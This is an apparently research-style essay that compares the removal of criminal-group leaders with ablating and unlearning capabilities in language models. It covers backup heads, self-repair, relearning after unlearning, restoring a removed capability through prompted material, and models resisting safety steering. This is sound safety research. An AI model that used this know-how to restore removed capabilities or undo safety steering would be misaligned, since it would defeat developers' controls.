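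In their model, each simulated person repeatedly decides whether to take part in crime and whom to stay in contact with. The choice depends on the person's role, the roles of the contacts, whether those contacts are criminals, and how the gains compare with the risks. People can form new ties only with their contacts and their contacts' contacts. Van Elteren and colleagues let the network settle, cut some people off to represent arrests, and watched what happened next. They chose whom to arrest in four ways:

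- at random
- by role
- by the number of contacts
- by betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of contacts between two others

After random arrests, many of the networks returned to their earlier state. Arresting people by role sometimes reduced crime and sometimes increased it. Arresting those with high betweenness reduced it most, but that effect was also temporary. After some arrests, a network committed more crime and had fewer visible ties, which would make it harder for police to trace.

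Some of this recovery is probably built into the model. An arrest removes a person but does not change what the others stand to gain or risk from crime. If a network has only one stable state under those conditions, it will tend to return to it. Van Elteren and colleagues found a single stable state when people's decisions were very uncertain, and the model matched the Dutch data best when uncertainty was high. The model therefore shows what happens if profits stay the same and willing people are within reach, but it is weaker evidence that real networks have such people.

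Other simulations point to the same targets but give different results for how much removing them helps. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) compared five strategies, with and without letting the network adapt. Three targeted people for their position in the network, and two targeted people who had money or the chemicals needed to make drugs. Removing people with high betweenness broke up the network in the fewest steps. But a broken network can reconnect, and Diviák (2024), who simulated the recovery of a real street gang's network in *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, warns that recovery can leave such a network more tightly knit than before. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), which describes research with the Dutch National Police, reports that arresting key people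 can split a network into smaller, more organized groups without making it collapse.

### When the trade outlasts the organization

Whether an organization survives or only its trade does matters more for drug networks than for terrorist groups. If a cartel breaks into four groups that together ship as much cocaine as before, the trade has survived the cartel's collapse. Customers still want drugs, so anyone who can supply them has a reason to take over the business, even someone who never belonged to the cartel.

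The main test is Mexico, where the government began a campaign against cartel leaders in the late 2000s. According to the political science site Good Authority, the cartels then fragmented and fought among themselves. The national homicide rate rose from about 8 per 100,000 people in 2007 to 23 in 2011, then fell to 17 in 2014. We can't conclude from these national figures that removing leaders caused the rise, because other things also changed in those years, including the number of soldiers and police fighting the cartels.

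Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, argues that removing a criminal group's leader may reduce violence at first because it weakens the group, but that violence then rises as the group splits and newcomers arrive to meet the demand for drugs. His data on Mexican groups generally fit this pattern, but violence fell early on only when the authorities arrested mid-level leaders, not when they killed leaders or arrested top ones.

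*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) compared places where the government had removed a leader with similar places where it had not. After the government captured or killed a leader, violence between traffickers rose, mostly in the first months, and homicides in the general population rose for longer. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only in places that mattered for transporting drugs. The two studies differ on whether violence falls at first, but neither finds that removing the top leader makes a place safer.

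A rise in killings is an ambiguous measure of survival, because it may mean that an organization has broken up, that rivals are attacking it, or that it is strong enough to fight back. These figures also don't measure how many drugs reached customers, so the evidence that the trade survived is mostly indirect. The figures do cast some doubt on Price's view that cartels replace their leaders easily. Somebody usually takes over the business, but several people may fight for control of it.

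The Sinaloa cartel has lost both of its best-known leaders, with different results. After Mexico extradited Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán to the United States in 2017, the cartel went on operating under his sons and his longtime partner, Ismael Zambada. American authorities arrested Zambada in July 2024, and by September his followers and those of Guzmán's sons were at war in Sinaloa. The vacancy was probably not the only cause. Zambada said that one of the sons had kidnapped him and flown him across the border, which would have given his followers reason to fight even if the succession had been clear.

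### Removing many people at once

A criminal group can replace the people it loses only if it has others left to do so. Arresting most of the group in one morning might therefore succeed where arresting only the leader fails, because the deputies and the friends of friends would go to prison too.

In *Can Precision Policing Reduce Gun Violence?*, Chalfin, LaForest and Kaplan (2021) studied gang takedowns in New York, in which police arrest many suspected members in coordinated raids and prosecutors charge them with conspiracy. The takedowns reached public housing developments at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in shootings where a takedown had happened with changes elsewhere. Shootings in and around the developments fell substantially in the year after a takedown.

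This outcome is nearly, but not exactly, the opposite of what happened on the 22 Boys' blocks. The New York study measured shootings, not whether the gangs survived, so a gang that kept selling drugs quietly would count as a success. Shootings may have fallen because the most violent people were in prison, because those who remained were frightened, or both. Police also tend to choose places where shootings have recently been high, so some decline might have happened anyway. Hagedorn and Rauch thought New York's drug crews of the 1990s had weak ties to their neighborhoods, and the same operation against a gang with stronger ties could turn out differently.

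A criminal group's recovery depends less on the number of arrests than on who is left. The FBI's operation against the Latin Kings targeted 18 leaders at once, including Zambrano's obvious successors, but had little effect because the people who appointed leaders were already in prison, where another arrest would not stop them. Van Elteren and colleagues cite a much larger example, Operation Venetic, in which police in France, Britain and the Netherlands made more than 800 arrests in 2020. Within months the Dutch authorities reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam, and the British drug market soon returned to record levels. Large seizures can reflect better policing as well as more drugs, but they show that the shipments had not stopped. The 800 people arrested far outnumbered the members of a typical street gang but were a small part of the European drug trade.

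Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, used a simulation to test how the scale of an attack changes its effect. They started from records of 16,847 drug sales among 7,295 users of a market on the darknet, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Removing the users who held the network together worked well on a large scale. When the attack reached only a small part of the market, removing many loosely connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more buyers and sales. Buyers there deal with strangers, so they can replace a supplier without help from family or friends, though they need some reason to trust the new one.

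## What the comparison predicts for networks

The research on groups suggests that a group keeps a function after losing the person who performed it if someone else can do the work and has what the work requires. Conversely, Price argues that removing a leader succeeds only if the leader matters to the group and is difficult to replace. Neither condition is specific to people, so something similar might hold for a neural network.

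That is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form: one system (the source, here the groups) resembles another (the target, here the networks) in some known respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. "Plausibly" means only that there is some reason to take the idea seriously before testing it. Benjamin Franklin argued this way in 1749 when he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that metal points attract the fluid, and proposed an experiment to see whether they also attract lightning.

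A long list of similarities is not enough to support a prediction, because many of them may be irrelevant to it. The philosopher Mary Hesse set two conditions for carrying a feature over from one system to another. The known similarities must be causally linked to that feature in the source, and nobody can have shown that its essential causes are missing from the target. An analogy can also mislead researchers for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and they searched spectra for matching patterns of frequencies until quantum theory supplied a different explanation. Each prediction below therefore comes with a result that would count against it.

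Nobody seems to have published a full comparison between removing an organization's leader and removing a capability from a neural network. The closest is a passage in *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014). The paper describes a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training example, so that no unit can depend on particular others being there. It compares this to conspiracies, suggesting that ten plots of five people each are probably a better way to cause havoc than one plot in which fifty people must all play their parts. But the paper is about how well a network handles new data, and it does not discuss removing a capability on purpose.

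### Matching the parts

| In a group | In a network |
|---|---|
| Deputies who can take over from the leader | Backup components |
| Roles spread through an institution | Functions spread over shared weights |
| Communal support | Related training data, general knowledge, information in the prompt |
| The group's age | The stage of training at which removal happens |

Deputies are the closest match. Engineers distinguish two kinds of spare part, called parallel and standby in NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a US government guide. Parallel parts all run from the start, and the system works until the last one fails. A standby part stays off until a switch turns it on. In the guide's example, a space probe's computer lasts 30 months on average and has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. Adding a second computer on standby raises that to 81%. Running both from the start would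 give about 70%, because the spare would be wearing out too.

A group can have both a co-leader who already shares the work and a successor who waits to take over. In a network, a component that always adds to the right answer is a parallel part, like the co-leader, and provides plain redundancy. Self-repair requires something closer to a standby part, whose contribution changes when another component is missing. The network has no separate switch for this, since the change comes only from the altered residual stream. Backups also need not be copies. Srivastava and colleagues argue that many copies of each unit would be a poor defense against random loss, just as repeating a message is a poor way to protect it from noise.

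Institutions and shared weights match less well. An institution's roles are still separate and can be charted. In a network, the same weights may take part in many functions, so there may be no weights that serve only the unwanted one. Institutional roles mostly help a group recover after a loss, whereas shared weights make it hard to remove one function without damaging others.

Communal support, which brings a group recruits, money and cover, is the loosest match because it corresponds to more than one thing in a network. A network can get related data through fine-tuning, which changes its weights, or facts through the prompt, which leaves them unchanged. General knowledge is already inside the network, so it resembles the skills of the remaining members more than support from the community.

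Age also needs interpretation, because a group builds up rules and contacts as it operates, while a network changes only in training. For a network, the relevant measure is how much training came before the removal. Freeman (2014) argues in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting* that the functions leaders provide change as their organization changes, and that removing leaders is most likely to work while they still provide those functions. This is a reason to treat age as a stand-in for whether the leader still provides them. A young group whose leader has already delegated everything should then survive his loss.

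### Prediction 1: removing one component fails where it has backups

If backups exist, removing one component should do little damage, and removing it together with its backups should do much more. Similarly, arresting a gang's president should do little damage if the people who appoint his successor remain free. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and foreign policy, argues that to the extent that targeted killing alone worked against al-Qaeda, it did so partly in cases where the United States killed many people across the network, including the middle managers who connected its leaders to its lower ranks.

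A simple formula shows how quickly backups add up. Suppose a leader is gone and there are k deputies, each of whom takes over successfully with probability q, independently of the others. The function is lost only if all of them fail, so

P(function survives) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.5 and k = 3, the probability that at least one deputy succeeds is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so three mediocre deputies are fairly dependable together. The same arithmetic supports the remark about conspiracies. If each plotter does his part with probability 0.9, a plot that needs all fifty plotters succeeds about 0.5% of the time. A plot that needs only five succeeds 59% of the time, and if there are ten such plots, at least one almost always succeeds.

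The formula depends heavily on independence, which NIST lists as the first assumption of its parallel model. Suppose the three deputies all hide in the same house. If a raid there decides the fate of all three, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of survival is 0.5, no better than with one deputy. Most real cases probably lie in between. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, from a software company's manual, describes the simplest way to handle them, with a common cause that disables every part at once. Let c be the probability of that event and r the probability that a deputy takes over if it does not happen:

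P(function survives) = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − r)^k]

With c = 0.2 and r = 0.625, each deputy still takes over with probability 0.5 (0.8 × 0.625), but the function now survives with probability 0.76 instead of 0.875. Adding more deputies cannot raise that probability above 0.8.

Components in a network could fail together in the same way, for instance if three backup heads all read information that one earlier head wrote. A frozen network's response to a given prompt can be deterministic, so q would have to mean the share of prompts on which a backup takes over. If all the backups fail on the same difficult prompts, the formula overstates their value. The formula also doesn't allow for a backup that replaces only part of what was lost.

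This prediction is confirmed only if ablating two components together does more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Showing that two ablations do more damage than one is not enough, since that is normally true of any two useful components. Suppose component A adds 2 points to the logit of the right answer, and B adds nothing while A works but 1.5 points when A is missing. Ablating A lowers the logit by 0.5, ablating B leaves it unchanged, and ablating both lowers it by 2. If ablating both lowered it by only 0.5, B would not be a backup for A. The prediction would fail if ablating the supposed backups left the compensation as strong as before.

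### Prediction 2: edits that leave the machinery in place are cheap to undo

An arrest removes a person but leaves the offices, rules and members in place. In Jordan's disputed account of Shining Path, the group survived its founder's capture in 1992 because it had an organized structure and no longer depended on him for its ideas. Much of that structure was gone by the time of the 1999 arrest.

Unlearning may change only the last steps by which a network turns knowledge into an answer. If so, a small change should be enough to bring the answer back, and relearning the material should take far less training than teaching it to a model that never learned it. The prediction would be wrong if an edit left the earlier steps intact and relearning still took as much training as first learning, provided that the edit had not slowed learning in general.

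The reasoning here risks circularity, as did defining an institutionalized gang by its survival. Recovery with little retraining can't serve as the evidence that the machinery was still there. Researchers have to establish that separately, for example by comparing the network's weights and internal activations before and after the edit.

### Prediction 3: removal lasts longer if the capability never formed or the network was rebuilt

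The group studies start with groups that have already begun to operate, so they show little more than that deputies cannot preserve an organization that never existed. The closest cases are the Chicago gangs whose hierarchies broke down only after they lost what had sustained them.

Half of the prediction is nearly true by definition. A model that was never taught a capability has no head start in relearning it, because that model is the baseline for measuring head starts. It is uncertain how close a developer can get to that baseline in practice. Filtering may miss some of the unwanted text, and a model may reconstruct the rest from related material. Rebuilding means training a fresh network to reproduce only the behavior worth keeping, but the old network's outputs might carry over traces of the rest. If a filtered or rebuilt network and a merely suppressed one start with the same low score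 and regain the capability equally fast, the extra work of filtering or rebuilding had no benefit.

### Prediction 4: outside supply can restore function even after lasting removal

A drug trade can outlive every member of a cartel because customers and growers remain. For a similar reason, Jordan recommended in a 2011 article for the Combating Terrorism Center that troop withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan follow bin Laden's killing, to reduce al-Qaeda's support and recruitment. For a network, the outside supply might be a chapter of a virology textbook that a user pastes into the prompt or a developer uses for fine-tuning. A model with no virology in its weights might then answer virology questions if it can still read and reason.

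The prediction would fail if models kept their general abilities but could not use the missing material when given it. The harder problem is telling whether a prompt that brings an answer back supplied what the model needed or got around a block on something it already knew. Giving the same prompt to a model of similar general ability that was never taught the material can help. If that model also answers correctly, the prompt and general knowledge were enough. If only the treated model does, the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

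### Prediction 5: early intervention lasts longer than late

Jordan and Price agree that young groups are the most vulnerable to losing a leader. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Price suggests this is partly because founders have to put a new group's mission into words, and successors are often worse at it. The evidence for this is mixed, since Price's earlier dissertation found no significant difference in death rates between groups under their founders and groups under later leaders. Freeman's explanation seems better to me, and it applies more easily to networks, since early in training a capability may still depend on a few parts that later training would supplement.

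To test this, researchers would remove the capability at different points in training and then compare how much training each model needs to relearn it. They would have to control how much unwanted material each model had seen, because a model treated late has usually seen more of it and may relearn faster for that reason rather than because of the timing. They would also have to match the training that follows removal. If that training includes the unwanted text, an early removal gives the network more time to learn the capability again. With exposure and later training matched, the prediction would be in doubt if relearning took the same amount of training after early and late removal, and the effect would be the reverse of the one predicted if it took more after late removal.

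### Where groups and networks differ

Members of a group have aims and can notice a loss, look for a successor, recruit strangers and take revenge, as Hamas did with several deadly attacks after Israel killed its bomb-maker Yahya Ayyash in 1996. A network's components have no aims of their own within the network and do not recruit others. Later layers may compensate for an ablation without having developed for that purpose.

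A model relearns a removed capability only if someone trains it. How long a removal lasts therefore depends partly on who has access to the weights. If nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model, it matters less that relearning takes little training, though a developer might still restore the capability by accident while training the model for something else. A gang under police pressure, by contrast, has to rebuild itself while the police try to stop it.

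This difference is essential in Hesse's sense for some of the predictions but not for others. The first prediction requires only parts that can do each other's work, and reliability engineers use the same reasoning for computers and pumps. The fourth relies more on how groups behave. Groups find their own supplies, so for networks the prediction can only cover what happens once someone provides the supplies.

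Networks are also much easier to study than organizations. A researcher can copy a network, remove a component from the copy, and run both on the same thousand prompts. Johnston had to compare successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, because nobody can rerun a war with the leader still in place. Researchers can also examine a network's weights, although interpreting them is much harder than copying them. If experiments on networks conflict with the analogy, researchers should trust the experiments.

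Finally, the group studies do not measure ability. Jordan's book records whether a group collapsed, how long it lasted and how often it attacked. By these measures, a group that could attack but chooses to wait looks weaker than it is, and one that has lost its bomb-makers still counts as a survivor. Network researchers can test for a particular ability and measure how hard it is to restore. They have little reason to measure survival, since the network is supposed to survive. A drug trade is a closer parallel, because the question there is whether anyone can still do the work.

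## Compensation inside a network that is not retrained

The best-known case of a network compensating for a lost part comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how it picks the name and called the heads involved the indirect-object circuit, after Mary's grammatical role. Earlier heads pass along which name appears twice. Three heads near the end, called the name movers, then attend to the other name and raise its logit.

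The model's answer is usually scored by a margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average margin of 2.57, of which the three name movers themselves contribute about 2.52. Ablating these heads lowered the margin by only 0.28, although losing their contribution should have brought it almost to zero, leaving the model about equally likely to choose either name.

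Wang and colleagues had found eight other heads, the backup name movers, that respond to the loss. Gong and colleagues measured these heads' combined contribution to the margin as 0.57 before the ablation and 1.68 after it, with no training in between.

The backups supply only about half of the recovery. Once the name movers were gone, the other 133 heads went from favoring the wrong name on balance (−0.77) to favoring the right one (+0.39), a slightly larger change than that of the backups. So an explanation of self-repair has to cover heads that stop favoring the wrong name as well as heads that start helping more.

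### Measuring self-repair

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output itself. Its total effect is how much the output changes when someone ablates it and everything after it may react. If no later component reads what it wrote, the two are equal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

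Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. Once ablated, it adds roughly nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the network made up 0.3 of the missing 0.5. If the logit falls by 0.8 instead, self-repair is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda treat that case as breakage, because later components depended on the head's output and work less well without it.

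For the margin in GPT-2 Small, the formula gives −0.28 + 2.52 = 2.24, which is 89% of what the three name movers had contributed.

The measure covers only direct effects. Some heads mainly prepare information for later heads and add almost nothing to the output directly. For those heads, the formula can show breakage but not whether another head took over the preparation.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, a much larger model than GPT-2 Small, using 1,209 prompts like the one about Honus Wagner. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn, replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts from the set. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after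 it. In the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

"The Hydra Effect" names this compensation after the monster that grows new heads, but acknowledges that the name is not quite accurate because the ablated network still does worse on average.

Ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the right answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also compensated by lowering it less. The attention layers did more of the compensating after early ablations and the MLPs did more after late ones, until at layer 23 the MLPs did nearly all of it. At that layer, the compensation was also close to proportional to the layer's direct effect on a prompt, with a linear fit explaining 92% of the variation.

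A toy model in the same paper shows why a small total effect is hard to interpret. Let the output be y = x + f, where x comes from the component under study and f from a later one that can react to it. Removing x changes nothing in either of these cases:

- Erasure: f = −x. The later component always cancels x, so y is zero with or without it.
- Self-repair: f = 0 while x is present, and f takes over x's old value when x is missing, so y stays at that value.

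An experimenter who looks only at the total effect sees zero both when x never influenced the output (erasure) and when x was entirely responsible for the output until something replaced x (self-repair).

### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, which is a broader test than names or sports trivia. The text included a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They repeated the experiment on other Pythia models and on GPT-2 and Llama models. They used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on an unrelated text. In every family, many heads in the later layers had smaller total effects than direct effects.

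The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. For some heads, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much ablation would change the logit. On some tokens, the later changes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head made the right token more likely. Rushing and Nanda concluded that the data fit no simple rule, such as late heads recovering 70% of their effect, and that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

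One mechanism they identified involves no later head or MLP at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller. The divisor drops from S to S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

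In an invented example, a token has a logit of 10, and one head's direct effect accounts for 0.5 of it. If ablating the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit becomes (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets nearly two fifths of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, with no components after it. On the tokens where the head mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation and in every case when they replaced the head's output with zeros. They estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but call the figure a rough indication. Elsewhere, the paper gives 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a smaller quantity.

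The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component P adds 1 to a logit and a later component N, which reads P's output, subtracts 0.7. Ablating P also removes the input that makes N subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Under the formula, the other 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though no other component does what P did.

Rushing and Nanda traced much of this repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B that layer has 11,008 neurons, and for one head, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons responded to different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was largest. Many other neurons made small changes that largely canceled out, so these few neurons are only part of the mechanism.

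### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Someone who wants to delete a function has to find its backups first, and ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to do it. A backup that adds little while the main heads work will look unimportant. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and score it by the difference:

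score = (effect of ablating the candidate with the main heads gone) − (effect of ablating it with them present)

Here, a head's effect is the size of the change in the model's whole set of predictions, so the method can be used without knowing the right answer. It counts only growth in that effect, not any importance the head already had.

They tested the score on the 141 heads of GPT-2 Small that are not name movers, using the eight known backups as the correct answers. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Their score reached 0.941. The best standard method that estimates a head's contribution from the intact model alone reached 0.665, and measuring importance only after the removal reached 0.758. Their ranking still had errors at the top, where four of the first eight heads were known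 backups.

The ranking depended on which heads were removed, not only on how much the removal damaged the model. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by ablation. Removing those trios instead of the name movers gave an AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

They also checked that the heads they found contribute to the repair. After ablating the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their ordinary outputs so that these could not respond to the ablation. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups and 0.27 when they held random heads, although the random result varied widely.

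The backups are less hidden than the comparison between 0.941 and 0.665 suggests. In one of the paper's control tests, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers in the intact model. This simple score reached 0.93, so the backups' connection to the name movers was visible before any ablation, even though their contribution was still small.

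The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In twelve tests covering four types of head, the score's rank correlation with independently measured repair was positive eleven times but averaged only 0.12.

### Compensation as a standing counterweight

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most of this research misdescribes compensation. In its account, the compensating parts were already working against the removed signal in the intact model, and deleting the signal releases them, much as taking a weight off one pan of a scale lets the other pan drop.

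A deletion cannot test this, because it compares only two states, present and absent. Ahmad and colleagues adjusted the signal gradually instead. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value that differed in one detail. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then set the core's activation by a dose λ:

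activation = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two versions of the statement, and Δ is the core's activation on the other version minus that on the current one. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation. At λ = 0 it carries no information about whether the statement is true, and at λ = −1 it has its activation for the other version.

At each dose they measured how much a later component r supported the right verdict. Between −1 and 1 the results fell close to a straight line:

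E(λ) = own + γ × λ

The number *own* is what r contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the core's signal changes that contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive.

One neuron in Mistral-7B has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. In the intact model, it lowers the margin for the right verdict by 0.79. When the core is neutral, the neuron lowers the margin by only 0.39, and when the core is reversed, it has almost no effect. Neutralizing the core therefore produces an apparent repair of 0.40, even though the neuron still pushes toward the wrong verdict.

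Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. This ratio does not describe language models in general, because the team picked components whose weights favor or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". They fitted each line at three doses and tested it at two doses in between, where the typical error was 9% of the component's range. The same responses appeared in versions of the models without instruction training, so pretraining must already produce them.

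Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the slopes from the weights alone. The better the core's output matched what a component reads from the residual stream, the steeper the component's slope tended to be (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), though the match did not predict the slope's sign. They take this as evidence that the coupling is a property of the model and not a product of the experiment. These correlations do not show that the coupling was active before the ablation, because a frozen network's weights determine all of its responses, including any that appear only after damage.

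Differences in dose may also explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. An ordinary ablation gives different prompts different doses, whichever replacement value it uses. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 Small, replacing the output with its average put 40% of the prompt pairs outside the range where the linear relationship holds.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the indirect-object circuit, reversing the signal in two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed it, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to head 7 in layer 10, which is not a backup head. The next steepest was −0.13. Earlier research had shown that head 7 suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Weaker suppression by this head would help explain why the heads outside the backup group changed so much in Gong and colleagues' data.

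### Where the two accounts conflict

The disagreement is partly about words, because a component can follow the straight-line law and still be dormant in the intact model. If own is 0.4 and γ is −0.4, the component contributes nothing at λ = 1, 0.4 at λ = 0 and 0.8 at λ = −1. Gong and colleagues prove with a mathematical example that dormant backups can look irrelevant, and the backup in their example behaves in exactly this way.

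A component with a negative slope can therefore either hinder or help the right answer. The Mistral neuron hinders it. The eight backups in GPT-2 Small together add 0.57 to the right answer in the intact model, and they oppose the name movers only in the sense that they add less when the name movers' signal is strong.

The two methods also tend to pick out different components. Gong and colleagues look for heads that become more important after the loss. A neuron whose opposition halves becomes less important, so it would rank low on their list, even though it contributes as much to the repair as a head whose help grows by the same amount.

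The remaining factual question is how the response changes as the signal weakens. A backup that switches on should stay flat at first and then rise at some point, whereas a standing counterweight should respond in proportion from the first small reduction.

Gong and colleagues have data on this. They turned the three name movers down in steps of a quarter and measured, at each step, how much it cost to ablate a backup as well:

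| Name movers reduced by | Average extra loss of margin from ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

That is very nearly a straight line, which supports Ahmad and colleagues' view. But the figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and averaging switches that flip at different points would also produce a roughly straight line.

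The dose experiments also allow for switches. Ahmad and colleagues report that a slightly curved line predicts the intermediate doses better than a straight one. They also say that their results do not rule out components that have almost no coupling in the intact model and become active only after ablation, and that their law does not cover such components.

Gong and colleagues present head 6 in layer 10 as their clearest example of a dormant backup, since its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they deleted three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012 for the same head, with a standard error of 0.007, which they could not distinguish from zero. The head may respond only to a larger loss than Ahmad and colleagues caused, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Ahmad and colleagues reversed two name movers, left the third free to respond, and measured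 the head's total effect rather than its direct effect.

Neither group ran the experiment that could settle the matter, which would be to reduce the same three name movers in many small steps and plot the direct and total effects of each backup head separately, on single prompts where possible. A flat stretch followed by a rise would mean that the head switches on, while a steady slope from the start would mean that the coupling was there all along.

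Their two figures for LayerNorm's contribution and Rushing and Nanda's figure all measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, even though they seem to.

| Study | What it did to the network | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replaced one head's output with its output on other text | Share of the head's direct effect that rescaling restored | About 30% |
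| Gong and colleagues | Set three name movers to zero | Share of the backups' growth that disappeared when rescaling was held fixed | About 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Reversed the core's signal, or pushed it further | Most that rescaling could explain of the change in a featured counterweight | 4.5% |

Deleting a component removes a vector from the residual stream, which usually shrinks the stream. Reversing a signal replaces one vector with another, so the stream's size changes less and LayerNorm has less to correct. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their 4.5% figure does not carry over to deletion, but their better argument does not depend on it. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can change the size of a neuron's opposition but cannot turn it into support. Several of their neurons did switch from opposition to support after the signal was reversed.

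LayerNorm probably accounts for a small part of the repair after a deletion. When Gong and colleagues held LayerNorm's rescaling fixed, their method separated the backup heads from other heads better, with an AUC of 0.983. Running a deletion and a reversal on the same components, each with and without fixed rescaling, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the type of intervention.

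### Recovery in the middle of a text

The compensation described so far happens while the model computes a single token. A model that writes a longer answer can also recover over several tokens, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream at every token to push the output toward some topic. They gave models 38 requests for explanations and steered them toward unrelated subjects. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability while the steering was still on.

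Such recoveries are rare. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved by doing so in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved this way in less than 1% of cases. None of the models started over in 7,892 answers without steering. The gap between the models might come from differences in size, design or training. The count leaves out answers that drifted back to the subject without explicitly starting over.

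Most of the correction seems to be a reaction to the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself less often in the same test. So a model can start over without detecting any steering.

On-topic text naturally makes further on-topic text more likely, which could explain some of the recovery that lasts after a correction. To measure this effect, McKenzie and colleagues compared text written after a real correction with text that continued an on-topic passage of the same length, with the steering on in both cases. The improvement over an answer with no such passage was 2.1 times as large after a real correction as after the on-topic passage. The on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the lasting recovery,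 and the source of the rest is unknown.

Twenty-six internal features were also associated with these corrections. Setting them all to zero reduced the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. This might understate the features' importance, since other features could compensate for their loss. An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic had a larger effect, raising the rate to 14.8%.

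Resistance to steering differs from self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's sense because steering adds a signal where an ablation removes one, and the recovery takes many tokens. An intervention can therefore work for the first sentence of an answer and fail by the third. This matters when steering is used for safety, because the model may undo a beneficial change as readily as a harmful one.

### Why self-repair arises

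Networks compensate surprisingly well when a researcher removes an attention head, given that ordinary use never removes one. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which favors redundant components during training. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not necessary, because they found compensation in a Chinchilla model trained without it.

They suggested a substitute, which they called natural dropout. Gradient descent may occasionally break a component while adjusting the weights, and a network that can tolerate this would do better in training. They offered this as a conjecture, and none of the later studies tested it.

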